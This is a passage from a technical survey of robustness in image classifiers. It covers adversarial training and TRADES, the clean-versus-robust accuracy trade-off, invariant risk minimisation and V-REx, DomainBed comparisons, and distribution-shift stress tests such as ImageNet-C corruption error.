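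Projected gradient descent (PGD) can miss the change to an input that raises the loss most. To see how likely that was, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't find changes that raise the loss much more, but they haven't proved it.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

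Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with *ε* = 8, its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 87.3%. Its accuracy on images altered by an attack (robust accuracy) was 56.1% against an attack of one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against 20. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it.

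These attacks used the network's own gradients. Images altered to fool other copies of the network were less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% on images altered to fool a separately trained robust copy and 86.0% on images altered to fool an ordinary copy.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on *ε*. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with three different values of *ε*. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each attack uses the same *ε* as the adversarial training.

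| Limit *ε* | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 1.0 | 69.9 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 0.1 | 57.8 |
| 8/255 | 92.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

Including clean images in every batch did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When half of each batch was clean, the network trained at 8/255 regained about five points of clean accuracy but lost about four points of robust accuracy.

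Robust classification also needs a larger network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training.

### TRADES

A classifier can fail on an altered input in two ways. It may have been wrong about the original, or it may have been right but so close to a decision boundary that a small change reversed the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that robust error is exactly the sum of these two kinds of error. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

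$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, *p<sub>θ</sub>* denotes the model's predicted probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far a small change to the input can move them. The search for this change starts from a slightly noisy copy of the input, because the divergence has zero gradient at the original. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses β, as here.

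Suppose one model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the worst altered copy, while another gives it 0.8 and 0.7. The first model has the lower ordinary loss, 0.11 against 0.22, but the divergence between its two predictions is larger, 0.31 against 0.03. The first model has the lower TRADES loss when β, the weight on the divergence, is below about 0.42, and the second does when β is higher.

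Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and measured its accuracy in per cent.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but the gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily as β grows. As β rises from 0.1 to 1, the network gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. From 1 to 5, it gains only about one. The loss of clean accuracy was far smaller on MNIST, probably because the task is easier. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 there lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

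Some of the apparent trade-off comes from the training method. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method under a similar attack. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% and 56.6%.

### A case where the two goals must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple data distribution in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, *x*<sub>1</sub>, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* features follows a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

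When *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature towards the wrong label changes its mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and their average gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't reverse *x*<sub>1</sub>, because it is always close to +1 or −1.

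Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker. With *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 1%, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19%.

This is because a classifier with an overall error of at most 1% can misclassify no more than a fifth of the 5% of clean inputs on which *x*<sub>1</sub> is wrong. When *x*<sub>1</sub> and the weak features indicate different labels, its output must therefore match the weak features at least 80% of the time. Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong label, so they conflict with *x*<sub>1</sub> on the 95% of inputs where *x*<sub>1</sub> is right. The classifier's output matches *x*<sub>1</sub> on at most a fifth of those, or 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, both *x*<sub>1</sub> and the weak features are wrong, and a classifier that predicted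 the opposite label whenever they agreed would lose more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness.

Giving up a little clean accuracy quickly raises the limit on robust accuracy. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of up to 76%, and one that uses only *x*<sub>1</sub> has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not resolve the conflict between the two, because it is a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues.

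### How the robust model comes to use other features

In a linear classifier, a weight *w* on a weak feature adds *wη* to the average score for the right label, and the attacker can subtract *wε*. If *ε* is at least 2*η*, the attacker can subtract more than the feature adds, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero. The feature *x*<sub>1</sub> agrees with the label on 95% of inputs, so its average contribution per unit of weight is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, far more than the 0.06 that the attacker can remove. Adversarial training therefore keeps only features whose average agreement with the label exceeds roughly *ε*, while ordinary training can use even those weakly related to the label.

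Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. When they removed the fragile features by hand, leaving an ordinary classifier only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one, at least on this easy task.

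They also used gradients to find which pixels most affected the loss of deep networks. In adversarially trained networks, these pixels followed edges and other visible parts of the object, but in ordinary networks they looked like noise. When the researchers allowed much larger changes, the altered images that fooled a robust network often looked like real members of another class. These comparisons support the idea that the two kinds of network use different features, although the researchers describe the gradient work as exploratory.

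### Whether real images force a trade-off

The conflict in this example depends on classes that overlap. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label changes at the end of every interval of length *ε*. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs fails on every input under attack, because the attack can always move the input across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

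Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are much further apart than this. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images with different labels differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031 (8/255). The classes in three other image collections were also far enough apart, after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

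If any two examples from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of less than *r*. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An example moved by less than *r* is still within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its classification stays the same.

This proof is a good reply to the claim that the trade-off is inevitable for these image collections, but it shows only that a suitable classifier exists. It assumes that the classifier can use every possible member of each class, which no training set provides. The proof would also work for random labels if all the images were far enough apart, so it doesn't show that a network could learn the classifier from a realistic amount of data. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods left large gaps between training and test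 accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust test accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They say that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose accuracy if robust training removed them.

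### More data, with or without labels

If the main difficulty is learning from limited data, more data should help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn and that the amount of training data is very important.

The extra data does not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and exceeded the best earlier robust accuracies by more than five percentage points. On a dataset of house-number photographs, unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from the same images with labels.

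Robust self-training trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a robust model on everything. The ordinary model is accurate on clean inputs, so most of its labels are right, and the robust model learns to match its predictions over a wider range of inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that, in regression experiments, this method had a lower robust error than either ordinary or robust training on the labelled data alone, and also lowered the ordinary error. TRADES is easy to extend in the same way because the second term of its loss doesn't use the label.

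However, extra data can also reveal a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when they had few training images, because resisting small changes helped to prevent overfitting. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full data set adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. Carmon and colleagues' result shows that a robust model can improve a great deal with more data, but it doesn't show that the model would eventually match an ordinary one on clean images.

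### The gap in July 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the most robust model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which was 5.9 points higher. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024.

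The original network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 45.8%. Both numbers have improved considerably since 2017, which a fixed trade-off would not allow. But the gap to ordinary models remains, and is larger on harder tasks. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The last column averages over every robust model for which Bunzel could find an ordinary model with the same architecture.

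| Data | Ten most robust models, average | Best ordinary model | Gap | Average gap, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 93.7 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 74.9 | 96.1 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 77.9 | 91.0 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates the loss in clean accuracy from robustness because that model may have a better architecture or more training data. The last column measures this loss more fairly, but it includes many older and weaker robust models, and the CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models. Only two robust models in the comparison had higher clean accuracy than their matched ordinary models, both by 0.4 points or less.

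The robust model with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 95.2%, combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Small networks are still much less accurate. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for improving clean and robust accuracy together, lists an established method with 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, that method's figures are 54.1% and 25.2%.

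### Fine-tuning without an attacker

Many developers now fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues examined how fine-tuning without adversarial training affects robustness. They fine-tuned 231 models from one pretrained image network, using seven strategies and six data sets, and tested them repeatedly during training. They measured adversarial robustness on five of the data sets, using a PGD attack limited to 1/255, and OOD robustness on the sixth, DomainNet. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, clip art and quick sketches, and the researchers trained on one style and tested on the others.

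Adversarial robustness rose briefly and then fell as clean accuracy kept improving. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps under several strategies. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%. The researchers found the same pattern with every strategy. They attribute it to the network first adapting robust features from pretraining, then picking up fragile features of the new data. That explanation fits the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but the researchers did not observe the features directly.

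Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, linear probing changes only the last layer, and the other five strategies change less than 4% of the parameters. To compare strategies, the researchers took the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both accuracies and measured the area under the curve they formed. A larger area means a better balance. On CIFAR-10, BitFit, which changes only the constants added within each layer, had an area of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing. On Caltech-256, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules into the network, had the largest area at 0.34, just ahead of BitFit at 0.33. Robustness also declined more steeply near the end of training on tasks with many similar classes, such as 200 species of bird.

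OOD robustness, by contrast, rose with accuracy on the training style, levelled off at a lower value and then fell only slightly, probably because of overfitting. The best accuracy on unfamiliar styles averaged 73% for full fine-tuning and 61% for linear probing, and the other strategies came close to full fine-tuning. A developer who stopped early to preserve adversarial robustness might therefore lose some accuracy on new styles.

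The contrast is informative, but it comes from one pretrained network and one OOD data set. The researchers also measured the two kinds of robustness on different tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

### Random alterations as a cheaper term

Ordinary data augmentation also trains on altered inputs, but chooses the alterations at random instead of searching for the worst one:

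$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb E_{T}\big[\ell(h_\theta(T(x_i)),\, y_i)\big]$$

Here *T* is a random change that should not affect the label, such as a small rotation, a crop or a reflection. Augmentation needs no extra gradient computations. Adversarial training does, and Zhang and colleagues say it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a more elaborate version. It puts each image through several short chains of random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blends the results with one another and with the original in random proportions, producing varied but still recognisable images. A second term in the objective penalises differences among the model's predictions on the original and two blended copies. The objective has the same form as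 that of TRADES, but uses random changes instead of adversarial ones. AugMix adds computation mainly because the model must run on three versions of each image.

Averaging the loss over random changes protects against an attacker much less than adversarial training does. Suppose that 99 of 100 possible changes leave an image with a loss of 0.01 and the last one raises it to 4.6. The average loss is only 0.06, so augmentation has little effect on this image, while adversarial training would reduce the loss of 4.6. Averaging is reasonable if the changes come from weather or a cheap camera, but not if an attacker is searching for the change that raises the loss.

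### Robustness to one change but not another

Stability training, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016, penalises a network for changing its predictions when random noise is added to the image. When Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images but 0.15% on images altered by a PGD attack.

Training against one attack may not protect a model from a closely related one. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against an attack that takes a single gradient step. With a large *ε*, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD. Their PGD-trained MNIST network was much more robust, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker slightly exceeded the limit used in training. It did, however, resist fairly large changes when the limit was instead on the total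 squared change to all the pixels.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues can also show how protecting against small changes may increase the damage from a large one. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> is the background in the cow-and-camel problem, and its agreement again falls from 95% to 5%. Suppose also that the weak features are fine details of the animal, which stay the same.

| Classifier | Training distribution | Small changes by an attacker | Background reversed |
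|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only, as adversarial training selects | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Adversarial training leads the model to rely on the background here because small pixel changes can't turn grass into sand. The training process doesn't include information about which large features will remain reliable in a new place. A developer could add some of that information by collecting photographs from several regions and recording where each one came from.

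## Penalising relationships that change between environments

Photographs labelled by region show which relationships vary between regions. If cows stand on grass in 90% of the pictures from one country and 80% of those from another, the link between grass and cows is strong but unstable, while the link between a cow's shape and its label may be the same in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a model to use only the stable relationships. It points out that developers usually shuffle data from different sources together before training, which destroys the information about which relationships are stable.

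A relationship that holds in several training environments is more likely to hold in a new one, provided the training environments differ in the ways that matter. Two random halves of one data set have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which relationships change between environments. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences but can also introduce new spurious correlations.

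### The two penalties

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. The representation is invariant if the same classifier is optimal for its features in every training environment. If the features include the background, the best classifier for the first country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the second, so no single classifier is best in both. Dropping the background from the features allows one classifier to be best in both.

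Finding the best classifier for each environment is a training problem in itself, which makes the exact version of IRM very hard to compute. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big|^2 \Big]$$

Here *R<sup>e</sup>* is the average loss in environment *e*. Φ is now the whole model, and *w* is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how the loss in one environment would change if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down. The first term penalises high loss, and the second penalises a model if rescaling its outputs could reduce its loss in any environment.

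Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the *m* training environments:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

The first term again rewards low loss, and the second rewards equal losses across environments. With β = 0, the objective is ERM. A large β can raise the loss in the easiest environment, because that is one way to make the losses equal.

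### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an artificial task in which the model has to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The researchers flip 25% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only colour therefore averages 85% in training and scores 10% in the test.

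*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two inputs, shape and colour. The inputs and the label each equal +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both penalties are then easy to compute by hand.

In the training environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the average label for the +1 colour is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the other, it is 0.6. A colour-only model performs best across both environments with outputs of ±0.7, which are too weak for the first and too strong for the second. The gradients in the IRMv1 penalty are 0.7² − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07 and 0.7² − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.07. For shape, the corresponding average is 0.5 in both environments, so a shape-only model with outputs of ±0.5 has a gradient of zero in each.

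| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, 90% environment | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Loss, 80% environment | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Sum of squared gradients (IRMv1) | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Variance of the losses (V-REx) | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Loss, test environment | 1.305 | 0.375 |

ERM selects the colour model because its training losses sum to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape model. IRMv1 selects the shape model when λ is above about 24.5, and V-REx does when β is above about 49.

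Group DRO, with the environments as its groups, would still favour colour, because colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two training environments and so predicts it better than shape does. The ambiguity set has to extend beyond these mixtures to cover the test environment. Krueger and colleagues extend it in another version of their method by allowing negative weights. For example, a weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment gives an environment where colour agrees 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of the time. The colour model's weighted loss is 8 × 0.325 − 7 × 0.185 = 1.305, exactly its loss in the test. Equal training losses would stay equal under any such weighting, which is why the variance penalty can protect against shifts larger than those in the training data. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler, more stable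 and more effective than training with negative weights.

Both groups of researchers trained small neural networks on the actual images, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM raised test accuracy by almost 50 points and lowered training accuracy by about 17. ERM's training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most any general rule could achieve, so the network must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. V-REx's lead over IRM is smaller than IRM's standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Krueger and colleagues note that some results in their comparison came from settings tuned on the test set, which a developer could not do for a truly new environment.

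### When a penalty rewards the wrong model

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs together would help, and a model can pass this check while still using colour. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour agrees with the label 80% and 75% of the time in training. Suppose a model's output is *a* times the shape plus *b* times the colour, and let ρ be the correlation between colour and label in a given environment. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is then

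$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.8a + \rho\,(1.6ab - b)$$

At *a* = 0.625 the bracket is zero, so ρ has no effect, and at *b* ≈ 0.33 the rest of the expression is also zero. The model with these values has no penalty in any environment, so adding more training environments would not rule it out. Its training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the shape-only model, so IRMv1 selects it. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the selected model's loss rises to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for shape alone.

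This is a flaw in the penalty, but the example is mild. All three models still follow the shape and give the same answers, so they differ only in confidence. A model like this exists only if shape predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time, so the problem does not arise with Colored MNIST's usual 25% label noise. The variance penalty would penalise this model because its two training losses differ.

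V-REx has a different weakness, which is that it can penalise the best prediction rule when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose two hospitals measure the same quantity and share the same best rule, but the second has a noisier instrument. If the rule's average squared error is 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second, the variance of the losses is 2.25. No model can remove the noise, so the only way to make the losses equal is to predict worse in the first hospital. The IRM penalty is zero for the best rule, since rescaling its predictions would not reduce the error in either hospital. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly on simulated tasks of this kind, where IRM did well.

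V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changed between environments, on all three versions of Colored MNIST that Krueger and colleagues built to test this. To check whether badly chosen settings explained the result, they tried 340 random combinations of settings on each version. When the mix differed greatly between environments, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials on the three versions. Even V-REx therefore usually failed without careful tuning.

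### More changing features than environments

Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one feature whose relationship to the label changes. Real photographs have many such features, including the background, lighting, season and camera. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that the number of these features can determine whether IRM succeeds. In their model, the label shifts the average of every feature. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies between environments for the others, which they call environmental features. When the observed data are a linear combination of all these features and the representation is linear, the best solution under the exact IRM objective is the best invariant model if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

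IRM can fail when there are two environments and two environmental features. Suppose the features are the greenness and brightness of the background, both with the same amount of noise. In the first country, a cow label shifts their averages by 1 and 3, and in the second country by 3 and 1. Neither feature has a stable relationship with the label, but their sum shifts by 4 in both countries. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than one that uses only the animal, so IRM selects it. In a third country where the shifts are −1 and −3, the sum shifts by −4, so it points to the wrong label. Training data from a third country would usually expose the problem, but with 100 environmental features the developer would need 101 environments.

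The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models also needs many environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the environmental features on almost all the training data but uses them, as ERM would, on inputs far from any training environment. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, yet it can be wrong on nearly every input if the relationships reverse in a sufficiently distant environment. This proves that a low penalty does not guarantee robustness, but not that training would find such a model. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorise where each one lies.

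### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both co-written the IRM paper, tested in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* whether specialised methods improve on ERM when every method gets the same network, data and tuning effort. Their test suite, DomainBed, had seven image data sets, nine methods and three ways of choosing a model. The data sets included Colored MNIST, rotated digits, wildlife pictures from different camera locations, and photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The researchers held out each environment in turn, trained on the rest with 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

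The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out environment, averaged over the seven data sets. CORAL and MMD, which have the highest averages, train the network so that its features have similar distributions in every environment.

| Source of the validation data | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
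| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| The test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three criteria. With validation data from the training environments, ERM also scored higher than the best published results on four of the data sets. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did so well because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that some rival methods might improve with the same changes.

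IRM's results depend on the data set more than the averages suggest. In the first row of the table, most of its one-point deficit comes from DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. In the last row, its small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six data sets, it averaged almost two points less than ERM.

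IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when the validation data came from the training environments, because such data favour the model that uses colour. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over three choices of test environment. Two of those choices are easy because they leave the reversed environment in the training data. Colour then agrees with the label only about half the time overall, so ERM gains little from using it. A model that scored 75% in those two cases and 10% in the third would average 53.3%.

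Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the data sets, and its average was within 0.1 points of ERM's. One reply to such results is that these benchmarks contain few harmful shifts, and in six of the seven DomainBed data sets, changing the environment probably doesn't change an image's correct label.

An average over environments can also hide a failure in one of them. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, add terms to the IRM penalty. The new terms train a second representation to hold environment-specific information, and penalise any dependence between the two representations among examples with the same label. Salaudeen and Koyejo report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and higher accuracy in the worst environment, but cite earlier evidence that ERM is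 often best in the worst environment too.

### The effect of pretraining

Most networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that many of the test results came more from this pretraining than from the training environments. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with retraining only its last layer, using ERM for both. Fine-tuning the whole network draws more on the training environments, so it should do better if the network is learning from them how to handle a new environment.

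On Office-Home, however, retraining only the last layer gave higher average accuracy in new styles than fine-tuning did, at 67.9% against 65.5% with a ResNet-50 network and 74.1% against 73.5% with ViT-B/16, a newer design. When the researchers used networks pretrained on images without category labels, fine-tuning was clearly better, at 57.3% against 43.4% for ResNet-50 and 68.0% against 61.0% for ViT-B/16. This supports their suspicion that ImageNet's labels had given the networks information about the test environments. Last-layer retraining did not have the same advantage on images that look very different from ImageNet's. On sketches in another data set, it scored 45.9%, against 77.1% for fine-tuning.

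Yu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. When they re-evaluated ten methods this way, the rankings changed, so some of the differences on the original benchmark may reflect how well each method preserves pretrained features. ViT-B/16 is small by the standards of 2026, and these experiments can't establish whether an invariance penalty would help a much larger pretrained model. On Office-Home, though, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by eight points, far more than any specialised method gained over ERM on average in DomainBed.

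## Measuring behaviour under distribution shift

Testing on held-out data from the training distribution did not show that the pneumothorax detector relied on chest drains, or which copies of ResNet-50 would perform best on pixelated images. Finding such faults requires other tests, and their results depend on how the tester chooses the data, how many examples there are, and which other models the tester uses for comparison.

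### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. An example of a contract is "The classifier is about equally accurate on every skin type." They describe three kinds of stress test: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some attribute and scores each part separately. D'Amour and colleagues did this with skin types, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues with chest drains. The method can expose a group on which the model does poorly despite a good average, but only if someone has recorded the attribute or is willing to label it, as the radiologist did for the drains. It can't show how the model would do in a new hospital, because the data still come from the old one. It also can't show whether a group's low score comes from a shortcut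 or, as with the subtle hip fractures, from harder cases.

A shifted test scores the model on data from a changed distribution. The tester can transform existing inputs, such as by adding blur, or collect new ones differently, for example with a type of retinal camera absent from training. The test can detect a fall in performance that nobody predicted, but it misses any shortcut that works equally well in the new data, as relying on chest drains might. The result is also an average, so it may not show which inputs caused the fall.

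A contrastive test compares inputs that differ in only one respect. D'Amour and colleagues tested the sentence-similarity models for gender stereotypes using sets of three sentences, such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They measured the model's similarity score between the doctor sentence and each of the other two. If the scores were 0.70 for the woman and 0.82 for the man, the difference of −0.12 would show that the model associates doctors more with men. DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with swapped X-ray markers was also a contrastive test.

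Contrastive tests give the most direct evidence that a particular feature affects the answer, but only for features that the testers thought to change. Stable answers may also be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" would pass any test of whether its answer stays the same.

### Measures and worked examples

The simplest measure for a stratified test is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group:

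$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \, \text{acc}_g$$

For models A and B from the first section, it is 20% and 95%.

ImageNet-C needs a more elaborate score because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If *E*<sub>*s,c*</sub> is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error of model *f* is

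$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all the corruptions. A second version, relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the error the corruption adds. The invented error rates below, in per cent, show how the two measures can give conflicting results.

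| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 265 |

The new model's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%, so it makes fewer mistakes than the baseline on corrupted images. Its relative corruption error is (265 − 5 × 24)/(350 − 5 × 44) = 145/130, or 112%, so it loses more accuracy to corruption than the baseline does. Similarly, among real networks, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and an mCE of 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets.

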